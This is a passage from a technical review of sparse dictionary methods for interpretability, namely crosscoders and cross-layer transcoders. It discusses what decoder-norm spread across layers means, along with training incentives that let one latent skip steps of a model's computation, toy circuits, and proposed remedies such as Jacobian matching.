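In "Denmark's capital", suppose the vector for the token "capital" contains only $q$ at layer 0. Attention in layer 1 brings in $p$ from the earlier word, and the MLP then adds $r$. An acausal latent can still read $r$ at layer 1 and write $q$ at layer 0 and $p+q+r$ at layer 1, with norms of 1 and 1.73. But the token's vector at layer 0 does not distinguish Denmark's capital from France's, so the norm there reflects only a correlation between $r$ and $q$, which was already in the stream.

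In a weakly causal crosscoder, a latent that reads layer 0 can't distinguish the two capitals either. The simplest exact solution is for the $q$ latent to write $q$ at both layers on every such token, and for a second latent, which reads layer 1, to add $p+r$ there. The second latent has a norm of 0 at layer 0 and 1.41 at layer 1, so its profile correctly starts at layer 1. Causal training helps most with features that depend on attention, and least with those that a single ReLU could compute from information already at the token.

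### Forward spread in weakly causal crosscoders

Even when a latent's decoder profile starts at the right layer, it provides little information about what later layers do with the feature. If layer 4 writes a feature and the residual stream carries it to layer 14, a weakly causal latent at layer 4 will write to all eleven layers. Weakly causal training doesn't help distinguish persistence from computation, because the latent still reconstructs the residual stream.

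The design can also make a persistent feature look narrow. Suppose a feature appears at layer 1 in half of all contexts and at layer 2 in the rest, and always stays in the stream. A latent that reads layer 1 can detect only the early cases, while one that reads layer 2 detects all of them but doesn't distinguish a feature that has just appeared from one already present at layer 1. If the first latent also wrote to layer 2, the reconstruction there would contain the feature twice in the early cases. So the first latent should write only to layer 1, and the second should take over at layer 2.

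If the feature can first appear at any layer, the same problem arises at every layer, and the dictionary may learn a separate latent for each, much like a set of ordinary SAEs. Other information at the token might reduce the problem by revealing when the feature arrived. The looser definition of a causal crosscoder avoids the problem, because a latent that reads both layers can detect that the feature is new, as an acausal one can.

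### The 2024 experiments

In the 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents as acausal ones to reach the same loss. Capacity probably explains part of this gap. If the latents are divided evenly among the layers, the average weakly causal latent can write to 9.5 layers, while every acausal latent can write to all 18. Features that appear at varying depths would widen the gap, because weakly causal crosscoders need extra latents to represent them. An acausal latent can also combine weak evidence from several layers, or use later layers to reconstruct earlier ones. The loss doesn't separate these advantages, so the gap doesn't measure how much acausal crosscoders rely on information from later layers.

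Weakly causal crosscoders compare better on training computation, where they were slightly more efficient than acausal crosscoders and slightly less efficient than separate SAEs. The researchers used a fairly simple implementation that spends most of its computation on decoders, even though few latents are active on any token. They thought that skipping the inactive latents might make weakly causal crosscoders more efficient than separate SAEs.

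The researchers also experimented with windows of neighbouring layers to save computation, but no window width stood out. Training a latent confined to 6 of 18 layers takes about a third as much computation as training one that covers them all, so the same computation can train three times as many latents. The researchers hoped to keep most of the benefit of sharing while using less computation, but a windowed crosscoder did only about as well as a smaller, global one trained with the same amount.

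A natural explanation is that most of the extra latents describe the same features again in different windows. If a feature's vector is in the residual stream at all 18 layers, a crosscoder with six-layer windows needs at least three latents to cover it. This supports the view that many latents are wide because something correlated with them really is present at many layers. But because these windows covered the residual stream, a feature that persists across layers needs repeated latents just as much as one computed jointly across them.

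Lindsey and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and found a mix of decoder-norm profile types. These profiles need to be interpreted differently from those of crosscoders, because a CLT reconstructs MLP outputs rather than the residual stream.

### What spread means in a CLT

The earlier four-layer model shows the difference. Here are the ideal profiles for a latent that starts at layer 1, with one new case in which layer 3 deletes the feature and puts nothing in its place:

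| Explanation | Norms in a residual-stream crosscoder | Norms in a CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Joint computation | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Amplification | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Persistence | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Relay | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1.41, 0 |
| Artifact (two features merged) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1.41, 0 |
| Deletion at layer 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

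The main advantage of a CLT for interpreting decoder spread is that persistence alone produces none.

A CLT latent can have a second large decoder norm at a later layer because that layer's MLP removes the feature rather than contributing to it, as layer 3 does in the last row. A short-lived feature can therefore have a longer profile in a CLT than in a crosscoder. The removal is visible in the decoder directions, since the vector at layer 3 points exactly opposite to the one at layer 1, but not in a profile that lists only norms.

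A later MLP might also compute a second feature from the first. If the second usually follows the first, one latent can write both from a layer where the model has not yet computed the second. A CLT latent can therefore do several steps of the model's computation itself, just as the weakly causal encoder computed the AND.

The CLT also leaves out attention because it reconstructs only MLP outputs. If attention heads in several layers each add part of a feature, the feature builds up in the residual stream, but the CLT's decoders aren't trained to reconstruct those additions. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged this gap and considered pairing a CLT with a weakly causal crosscoder for the attention outputs. Ameisen and colleagues instead kept the original attention layers and held their attention patterns fixed when tracing a prompt. A feature can therefore have a narrow CLT profile even if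 many layers build it through attention.

The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues makes wide profiles cheap. For each latent it adds

$$\lambda\tanh\big(c\,\|d_i\|\,f_i\big),$$

where $\|d_i\|$ is the length of the latent's concatenated decoder and $c$ is a constant. The hyperbolic tangent rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. Suppose a latent that writes to one layer has $c\|d_i\|f_i=1$. It costs $0.76\lambda$. If it writes equally strongly to four layers, its concatenated length doubles and the cost rises only to $0.96\lambda$. Four separate latents would cost $3.05\lambda$. Once a latent is strongly active, the penalty comes close to a count of active latents, and adding a layer is nearly free.

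Hansen reported on the forum LessWrong trying the summed norm inside this penalty for CLTs on Qwen 3 models. The decoder norms then varied over a wider range, but the number of active latents still differed between layers about as much as before. Changing the norm may have limited effect while the tanh still flattens the penalty.

### How far open CLTs write forwards

In the two public CLTs discussed earlier, most latents that did not align with an MLP neuron had more than 0.8 of their decoder norm in later layers, and a late-layer group that did align had around 0.5. For a latent that reads at layer $k$, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calculates this share as

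$$\text{later share}=\frac{\sum_{l>k}\|d_i^{\,l}\|^2}{\sum_{l\ge k}\|d_i^{\,l}\|^2}.$$

The norms are squared, which gives the longest decoder vectors extra weight.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on how many layers remain. A latent that reads at layer 0 of a 26-layer model has 25 later layers to write to, so equal norms everywhere would give it a later share of 25/26. At the layers that the paper examined, an even profile would give:

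| Model | Latents' read layers | Later share with an even profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 0, 6, 12, 18 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 0.94, 0.92, 0.88, 0.75 |

In the early layers, a share of 0.8 is below the value an even profile would give. For Gemma latents that read at layer 0, it would fit a profile whose first norm is 2.5 times as large as each of the 25 others. For Llama latents that read at layer 12, however, a share above 0.8 is higher than the even value. If the general pattern holds there, these latents write more strongly to the average later layer than to their own.

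The later share also doesn't distinguish a latent that writes to many later layers from one that writes strongly to a single later layer. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 at its own layer, one of length 2 at the next layer, and nothing elsewhere has a later share of 0.8. If later MLPs produce larger outputs and the decoders keep the original scale, the later share also rises even when the latent explains the same fraction of each MLP's output. Full profiles would be more informative, with each layer's value divided by the typical size of its MLP output.

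The aligned group's later share of 0.5 is lower but in some ways more surprising. An MLP neuron writes only to its own layer, so a latent that reproduced one neuron and nothing else would have a later share of 0. A share of 0.5 means that half the squared norm is in later layers. For a Llama latent that reads at layer 12, that could mean three later vectors, each 58% as long as the one at layer 12. Even latents whose input side closely matches a real component of the model also predict a good deal of what later MLPs do.

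The paper found that the more closely a latent's encoder aligned with a neuron, the less the latent wrote to later layers. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers and models. The paper tentatively suggests that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model's own computation.

This inference relies partly on an experiment with a PLT, which has no cross-layer decoders. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's *Jacobian* (the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output) had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's Jacobian. The neuron-aligned latents alone reached the same value, while the other latents reached about 0.05. So the latents that write furthest forwards in a CLT seem to be the kind that match the MLP's computation poorly in a PLT.

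But joint computation would produce the same negative correlation. If a feature is in cross-layer superposition, many neurons in several layers compute it together, so we shouldn't expect its latent to align with any one of them. We should expect low alignment and a high later share from such a feature as well as from an artifact. The paper draws no conclusion about whether the non-aligned CLT latents are faithful, and it describes this part of the work as preliminary.

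One useful check would be to repeat the measurement on dictionaries of different sizes. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training CLTs, report a CLT for the same Llama model with 65,536 latents per layer, compared with 32,768 in the public one. If the later share fell substantially in a larger dictionary trained in otherwise the same way, competition for places would be a likely cause of the spread. (The decoder formula printed in their paper leaves out a latent's own layer. Taken literally, it would make every later share equal to 1 and leave the first MLP with no latents to reconstruct it, so it is probably a slip.)

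### Gemma Scope 2

The largest set of causal dictionaries so far comes from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 language models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe weakly causal crosscoders for all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and CLTs for the two smallest. They chose weak causality so that latents could not use later layers to encode earlier ones. To limit computation, they skipped most of the work for inactive latents, much as Lindsey and colleagues had suggested.

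Each of these crosscoders covers only four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. In the 27B model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. A latent that reads at layer 16 therefore has a profile of four points, with fourteen layers between the first and the second. If its norm is high at both, the feature may have persisted throughout, or the model may have computed something new from it somewhere in the gap, and the profile can't show where.

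Two training choices probably favour wide profiles. One is the main sparsity penalty, which depends on the number of active latents and not on the lengths of their decoders. As with TopK, a latent that already writes to layer 16 can therefore write to the other three layers without increasing the penalty.

The other is the starting point for training. McDougall and colleagues built each multi-layer dictionary from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Joining the SAEs directly gave them many latents for the same concept at different layers. So they went through the SAEs from the earliest layer to the latest, and whenever they selected a latent, they excluded the later-layer latents most similar to it. They measured similarity by the dot product of the early latent's decoder and the later latent's encoder.

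A feature that persists in the same direction therefore tends to start training with one latent, at the earliest layer where the procedure selected it. Training then has to make that latent write to the later layers to reconstruct them. A relayed feature is more likely to start with two latents, because the copy points in a new direction and the similarity test can miss it. Later training can change both arrangements, but the difference in profile width may partly survive. A comparison with crosscoders trained from random initial weights would show how much of the difference survives.

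The CLTs offer a more direct test of relay and amplification. McDougall and colleagues trained each one both with and without *skip connections*. A skip connection adds a learned linear map from an MLP's input straight to its predicted output:

$$\hat m^{\,l}=W_{skip}^{\,l}\,x^{l}+b^{\,l}+\sum_{i\,:\,l\in W_i} f_i\,d_i^{\,l},$$

where $x^l$ is the input to the MLP at layer $l$ and $\hat m^{\,l}$ is its predicted output. In the four-layer relay, layer 3 reads $u$, erases it and writes $v$. The matrix $(v-u)u^{\top}$ does exactly this, so with a skip connection the latent no longer needs to write anything at layer 3. Amplification is also close to linear if the MLP adds more when the feature is stronger. A nonlinear computation shared between several MLPs would still need latents.

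A researcher could compare decoder profiles between the two versions of a CLT, with the same dictionary size and number of active latents. If adding the skip connections removed most of the later norm, relay and amplification would be the likely sources of the spread. The test would be imperfect because one matrix per layer has to handle every feature at once. When features overlap, a map that copies one also copies part of its neighbours, so the latents might still have to do some of the relaying.

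## When one latent replaces several steps of computation

A latent that writes to many layers can leave out a step of the model's computation. Suppose layer 3 produces a representation of Copenhagen, and layer 7 uses it to produce a representation of Denmark. A CLT latent that reads at layer 3 could write Copenhagen at layer 3 and Denmark at layer 7, so the dictionary would not need a layer 7 latent for Denmark. The dictionary might reconstruct both MLP outputs exactly, but a circuit diagram would show no arrow from Copenhagen to Denmark.

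Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the usual way of training CLTs encourages one latent to replace several steps of computation. They distinguish joint computation from a *multi-step circuit*, in which a later layer reads an earlier layer's result and computes something new from it. They treat nearly perpendicular write directions in the two layers as unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. That seems too strong, because a relay also writes in a new direction, and layers that compute a feature jointly can too.

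### Why training might skip a step

A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough (the universal approximation theorem). A CLT's early latents can write directly to every later layer, so together they act like one very wide layer and could, in principle, imitate a deep computation in a single step.

Shallow imitations usually need many more units, but Lange and colleagues argue that this may not push a CLT back towards the model's own steps, because the training penalty is on active latents, not on the total number of latents. Some latents at layer 0 must be active anyway to reconstruct the first MLP. Giving one of them another decoder vector adds little to the penalty, while activating a new latent at a later layer adds a lot.

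The loss that Ameisen and colleagues used supports this premise. One term is a tanh penalty on the concatenated decoder norm, which barely increases when a strongly active latent gains extra decoder vectors, as calculated earlier. The other is the squared error between each MLP output and its reconstruction. Neither term measures which earlier activations the output depends on, so if a shortcut reconstructs the outputs equally well with a smaller penalty, training will push the crosscoder toward it.

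Even if extra decoders add little to the training loss, one latent can't always replace several steps of computation. The CLT sums the outputs of its latents, so two active latents can't produce a third result that depends on both being present. For an early latent to write the result of a later nonlinear step, its encoder must pick out the tokens where that result occurs. The argument is therefore strongest where a single threshold on early activations can identify those tokens.

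### A Boolean circuit with two steps

Lange and colleagues tested the argument on a small model whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The model has two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

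If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 has one neuron,

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only when both XORs are true. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on the 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both used *JumpReLU*, an activation function that sets inputs below a learned threshold to zero, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly.

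The PLT recovered the second step. Its layer-1 encoder read only from the directions of the intermediate results $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it activated only when the whole expression was true. It could have read from the original inputs instead, because they are still in the stream at layer 1.

With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT never activated a latent at layer 1 and instead used eight latents at layer 0 as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and they set the intermediate values and the final result directly. The other four each detected a case in which one of the XORs was false. Someone reading the CLT would conclude that layer 1 computes nothing, but the model can't produce $i$ without that layer's single neuron. Cutting the interaction between the two layers also broke the computation, so the layers weren't computing the result jointly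 either.

We can see why the lookup table is attractive from a simplified version. The latent

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

is 1 on the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 0 on the other fifteen. A CLT could have one such latent for each of the 12 inputs where at least one XOR is true. On the remaining four inputs both layers output zero, so it needs no latents for them. The alternative is to copy the model's five neurons. Here is the average penalty per input for each dictionary, leaving out $\lambda$ and any rescaling of the outputs:

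| Penalty | Five latents that copy the neurons | Twelve lookup latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Concatenated norm | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| Summed norms | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Tanh of concatenated norm ($c=1$) | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Tanh of summed norms ($c=1$) | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The lookup table wins under every penalty. When the expression is true, the faithful dictionary has three active latents and the lookup table has one, which writes $e+g$ (for example) at layer 0 and $i$ at layer 1. Part of the saving comes from cheap decoder vectors at layer 1. The rest comes from merging $e$ and $g$, which lowers the penalty even when the norms are summed. (The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained was less tidy, with about two active latents per input. They had standardised the outputs, so it probably had to write something even where the model's neurons were silent.)

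A lookup table needs few latents here because there are only 16 inputs. If the model instead combined 20 XORs, five latents would become 41, but a table would need about a million just for the inputs that make the expression true. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in higher dimensions. In text, however, some combinations are much more common than others, such as the wording of common software licences, and a dictionary could save a good deal by covering only those.

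An unfaithful dictionary should also fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, when $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$, the model computes $e=2$ and $i=1$, and the five copied latents give the same values. The twelve lookup latents reconstruct $e$ correctly but give $i=0$, because they don't compute $i$ from $e$. Faithfulness matters in practice because researchers often want to predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested. Agreement on unusual inputs still wouldn't prove that a dictionary uses the model's steps, just as two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

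### Where the active latents are

The circuits in language models aren't known in advance, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs that early latents replace later ones. If they do, a CLT should have many active latents in its first layers and few in its last.

They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 latents per layer. They aimed for an average of about 12 to 15 active latents per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. Joint training doesn't explain the difference, because they also trained all the PLT layers together with one summed loss. The layers' activations are unlikely to explain it either, since they were the same for both.

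This shows that early latents take over work from later ones, but it doesn't show that they skip steps of the computation. A CLT is supposed to need fewer late latents if several layers compute or amplify the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to expect a lot of amplification. The residual stream grows with depth, so a model has to keep strengthening an early feature for later layers to read it easily.

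The concentration at layer 0 also isn't universal. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the number of active latents peaked at layer 16. They measured how hard each layer was to reconstruct by giving every layer 10 latents. The unexplained share of the variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. When the number of latents per layer was free to vary, it mostly followed this difficulty, with a correlation of 0.85 across layers 5 to 27. The first layers got more latents than expected from their difficulty, and the last nine got so few that their reconstruction became worse. So there is a bias towards early layers, but in this model the difficulty of the middle layers outweighed it.

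Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy for the imbalance was to replace the concatenated norm in the penalty with the sum of the per-layer norms. They had not tried this, but when Hansen did with Qwen 3, it barely changed the imbalance. The wider range of decoder norms also made the constant inside the tanh harder to set, and Hansen suggested adding a separate penalty on the norms.

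That counts against the concatenated norm as the main cause. The calculation for the Boolean model suggests why the change might have so little effect. With the tanh, summing the norms raises the penalty for the lookup table only from 0.62 to 0.63, compared with 0.95 for the faithful dictionary. Hansen's observation is informal, and he gave no figures.

One of the comparison runs by Zhuo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its penalty counted active latents and ignored decoder norms, yet the number of active latents per layer still ranged from 1.35 to 28.49. The concatenated norm therefore can't have caused the imbalance in that run. But such a penalty doesn't increase when a latent writes to later layers, so the run doesn't refute the broader claim that the imbalance comes from placing little or no penalty on decoders. To test that claim, a researcher would have to penalize later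 decoder vectors substantially, without a tanh that flattens the difference in penalty.

### Which layers get the credit

Lange and colleagues next compared attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active latent contributed to a model's prediction. They used an existing CLT and existing PLTs for Gemma 2 2B, on several dozen prompts that mixed memorised passages, hand-written sentences and random text from the internet. For each prompt they took all the edges with positive weight and calculated the share that came from latents in layers 0 to $n$:

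$$C(n)=\frac{\sum_{l=0}^{n}\sum_{e\in E_l}w_e}{\sum_{l}\sum_{e\in E_l}w_e},$$

where $E_l$ is the set of edges from latents at layer $l$ and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. For the PLTs, this share rose roughly in a straight line with depth. For the CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

The measure itself produces part of this contrast. Ameisen and colleagues note that an edge from a CLT latent combines the effects of everything it writes at every layer. If a latent reads at layer 0 and writes mostly at layer 15, $C(n)$ counts its effect at layer 0. A CLT that correctly merged a long chain of amplification would therefore also look top-heavy. The two dictionaries also came from different projects, so they differed in more than whether a latent could write to later layers.

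Ameisen and colleagues also found shorter paths in their 18-layer model. In their graphs for the analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from an input token to the prediction had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, for dictionaries of 10 million latents each. They consider this one of the main advantages of CLTs, because shorter paths are easier to understand.

In this example, however, the shortening may have removed something real. In the PLT graph, a chain of Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents kept strengthening each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the model works as the PLT graph shows, they write, the CLT is "mechanistically unfaithful" here. This is harder to dismiss than plain amplification, since Copenhagen and Denmark are different features and each influences the other.

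### The MIT licence

In their most detailed example, Lange and colleagues study how Gemma 2 2B completes a text it has memorised, the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. The researchers wanted to know whether the model only recalls the phrase or also uses its general knowledge of language.

In the PLT circuit, two groups of late latents together produced the prediction. One promoted forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more present-tense verbs. The researchers concluded that the general circuits were still active, with memorisation added as a correction.

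The CLT circuit also had a latent for "sell" and another that activated on the commas in this particular list. But these connected mostly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which either identified single tokens or were active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list group. From this circuit alone, they would have concluded that the model had memorised the phrase and used no general grammar.

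They then tested whether the verb-list latents were specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The latents activated where expected in 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. Steering the latents at −0.7 times their strength made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a made-up licence, the same intervention produced words like "publishing" and "licensing".

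This makes it unlikely that the latents just memorise the licence, so it would be wrong for a CLT to merge them into a licence latent. The steering result is weaker evidence that the model uses them as a step, because the latents promote present-tense verbs, and subtracting their output should make other verb forms more likely wherever the model would otherwise have used the present tense. The CLT may also have lacked a verb-list latent for an ordinary reason, such as a lack of room in its dictionary.

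Without a known circuit, the error could also be in the PLT. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may recall the licence with a shallow lookup, while the PLT shows intermediate steps that don't exist. A PLT can't write an early result directly into a later layer's output. If the later MLP computed its output from information in the stream since layer 0, the PLT would still need a latent at that later layer, and the path might look longer than it is.

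Interventions haven't shown a large advantage for either design. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed their 18-layer model and its CLT and PLT replacements in the same way, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer after the intervention, the change in the CLT replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the change in the original model, but the agreement got much worse over several layers. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their errors in the size of the change were smaller after one layer, but built up slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. If CLTs routinely skipped important steps and PLTs found them, we would expect a clearer difference, though an average over many perturbations could hide failures on particular circuits.

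The standard scores for attribution graphs don't establish whether one latent has replaced several steps of the model's computation. The *replacement score* measures how much of the input's influence on the prediction passes only through latents, without going through the nodes that represent reconstruction error. It was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for PLTs on one of the prompts Ameisen and colleagues display. But the Boolean CLT has no reconstruction error, so it would get a perfect score even though it misses the second step.

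### Single-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

A PLT has to reproduce each MLP's output from that MLP's own input, so it can't skip a layer, but it can still use a different mechanism within the layer. Olah (2025) gives an example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note whose claims he asks readers to treat with low confidence.

The model takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. Two ReLU neurons per input do this exactly:

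$$y_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

Most inputs in the training data were zero, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learned latents that almost exactly matched the model's own neurons. Olah then made one example, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activated on $p$ and output $p$, although the model did not treat $p$ specially. The latents for the three separate inputs also rotated so that they did not activate on $p$.

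The reason is the same as in the Boolean model. On $p$, the model's mechanism needs three active latents, while the memorising mechanism needs only one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty. If that holds for real dictionaries, we should trust transcoders, including PLTs, least on text like the MIT licence.

The difference between the two mechanisms shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of responses to small input changes. For example, the latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ could write $p$ with exactly the right strength. At $p$, the two Jacobians for the first three inputs would be

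$$J_{\text{model}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x_1$ falls by 0.1, only the model's first output falls, whereas all three of the transcoder's outputs fall because one latent controls them.

Olah therefore proposed *Jacobian matching*, which adds the squared difference $\|J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$ to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive. But the same quantity, up to a constant, is the average of

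$$\|J_{\text{model}}\,v-J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

over random vectors $v$, and a computer can calculate this cheaply for one $v$ at a time. In the toy model, the new term removed the memorising latent and left the others slightly rotated.

Matching the Jacobian has two known difficulties. A transcoder might learn latents with large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian while barely activating. Perfect matching may also be undesirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one strong component for the feature and nine weak ones that a transcoder does not need to copy.

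Evidence from larger models also suggests caution about using PLTs as the reference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which found poor Jacobian agreement at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, also trained pairs of transcoders at that layer that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the roughly 256,000 latents in each transcoder, only about 20,000 had a close match in the other, and most of those also closely matched individual neurons. Researchers could check whether the verb-list latents match neurons or reappear when the PLT is retrained. Either result would make it less likely that the latents are artifacts of its training.

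Even when a transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output almost perfectly, its individual latents can be noticeably wrong. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests dictionaries on a model whose true features are known. In that test, a single-layer transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but the directions it wrote had an average cosine of 0.709 with the true ones. The average for an SAE was lower, at 0.465, so transcoders still seem to be the better tool for recovering what an MLP does.

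### Changing how CLTs are trained

Besides summing the norms, Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to training, none of which they had tested systematically. One is to penalise large differences between layers in the number of active latents. This might make a CLT learn spurious latents at a layer that does very little, and it reduces the imbalance without making any individual latent more faithful.

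Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. It would also prevent a latent at layer 0 from writing a result that the model computes at layer 30. But it wouldn't have helped in the Boolean model, where the skipped step is in the very next layer. It would also require repeated latents for features that many layers amplify, and avoiding that repetition was the reason for using a CLT.

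They also suggest rewarding latents whose activations follow those of real neurons at each layer. This would discourage a lookup table that has no latents at a layer where the model does a lot of computation. Superposition makes this difficult, because a feature that many neurons compute together won't follow any one of them closely.

Jacobian matching is more complicated in a CLT than in a PLT. It would help at layer 0 of the Boolean model, where $e$ depends only on $a$ and $b$, because the lookup latent makes $e$ also depend on $c$ and $d$. A CLT that kept $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ separate could still compute $i$ with four extra latents at layer 0, but it would then have as many active latents as the faithful dictionary, which would remove most of the incentive to skip the step.

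Applying the same penalty to layer 1 would go further. The mismatch there would be large, because the model's $i$ depends on what layer 1 reads, while $i$ in the CLT with no active latents there does not. But it would also penalize a correct description of joint computation. If layers 5 and 6 each detect the same evidence, a single latent that reads at layer 5 and writes to both doesn't depend on layer 6's input either. The loss would therefore discourage all writing to later layers, and a CLT trained this way would become more like a PLT.

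### What carries over to crosscoders

The incentive to merge features carries over to crosscoders trained on the residual stream. The Boolean model's second step has the same form as the earlier example, where the model computes a feature exactly when two others are present, with $e$, $g$ and $i$ in place of $p$, $q$ and $r$. Merging the three latents lowered the summed penalty by 37% in that example. In the CLT, the same merger lowers it from 3 to 2.41, or 20%. If anything, the residual stream strengthens the incentive, because $e$ and $g$ stay in the stream and the crosscoder would otherwise have to write them twice.

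The error means something different in a CLT than in an acausal crosscoder, though. A CLT can replace the model's MLPs, so a missing latent at layer 1 implies that layer 1 does no work of its own. An acausal crosscoder can't run in place of the model, because its latents read from later layers. Its merged latent is misleading only if someone takes the norm at layer 0 as evidence that $i$ was present there, or draws a circuit without separate arrows from $e$ and $g$ to $i$.

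Weakly causal crosscoders are closer to CLTs, since each latent reads at one layer and writes forwards. But we would learn less about them from counting the active latents at each layer. Even if every feature were computed once and then persisted, early latents would have to write to all the later layers to reconstruct the residual stream, and later layers would need few new latents. In that case, a faithful dictionary would show the same imbalance as the one in GPT-2.

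The attribution results for Gemma 2 2B and the MIT licence don't transfer directly to crosscoders, because they concern circuits built from transcoders. Demou and colleagues found something similar in crosscoders, where latents with evenly spread decoder norms usually depend on only one or two layers. The lookup latents in the Boolean model follow the same pattern, reading at one layer and writing at both. However, a crosscoder could also show this pattern when one layer writes a feature and the residual stream carries it forward.

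## Which layers a latent's activation depends on

A crosscoder's encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a latent can write to eight layers even if its activation depends on only one of them. Demou and colleagues measured how latents both read from and write to layers in crosscoders for four language models. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that a wide decoder profile can be misleading.

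### Two coherence scores

*Norm coherence* reduces a latent's decoder-norm profile to one number:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}}=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|d_i^{\,l}\|}{\max_l\|d_i^{\,l}\|}.$$

A latent's norm coherence is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and $L$ if its decoder norms are equal at all $L$ layers. A latent with norms of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.6 has a norm coherence of 1.7 out of a possible 3.

*Functional coherence* uses the same ratio for the encoder. Because the encoder adds up one term per layer, replacing a layer's activations with zeros removes one term. Let $f_i(x)$ be the latent's normal activation and $f_i(x^{-l})$ its activation without layer $l$. The score is

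$$c_i^{\text{func}}=\frac{\sum_{l}S_i^{\,l}}{\max_l S_i^{\,l}},\qquad S_i^{\,l}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{f_i(x)-f_i(x^{-l})}{f_i(x)+\epsilon}\right|\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If three layers contribute 3, 1 and 0 to an activation of 4, the values of $S$ are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the score is 1.33. The zeros only change what the crosscoder reads. The language model itself runs as usual, so the score doesn't measure how its later layers would respond to a change in an earlier one.

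The researchers trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight consecutive layers from the middle of each model. These were layers 2 to 9 (counting from zero) of 12 in GPT-2 Small, 8 to 15 of 24 in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and 9 to 16 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used BatchTopK with an average of 64 active latents per token.

On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8. Functional coherence, measured on 10 million tokens held out from the crosscoder's training, averaged about 2.

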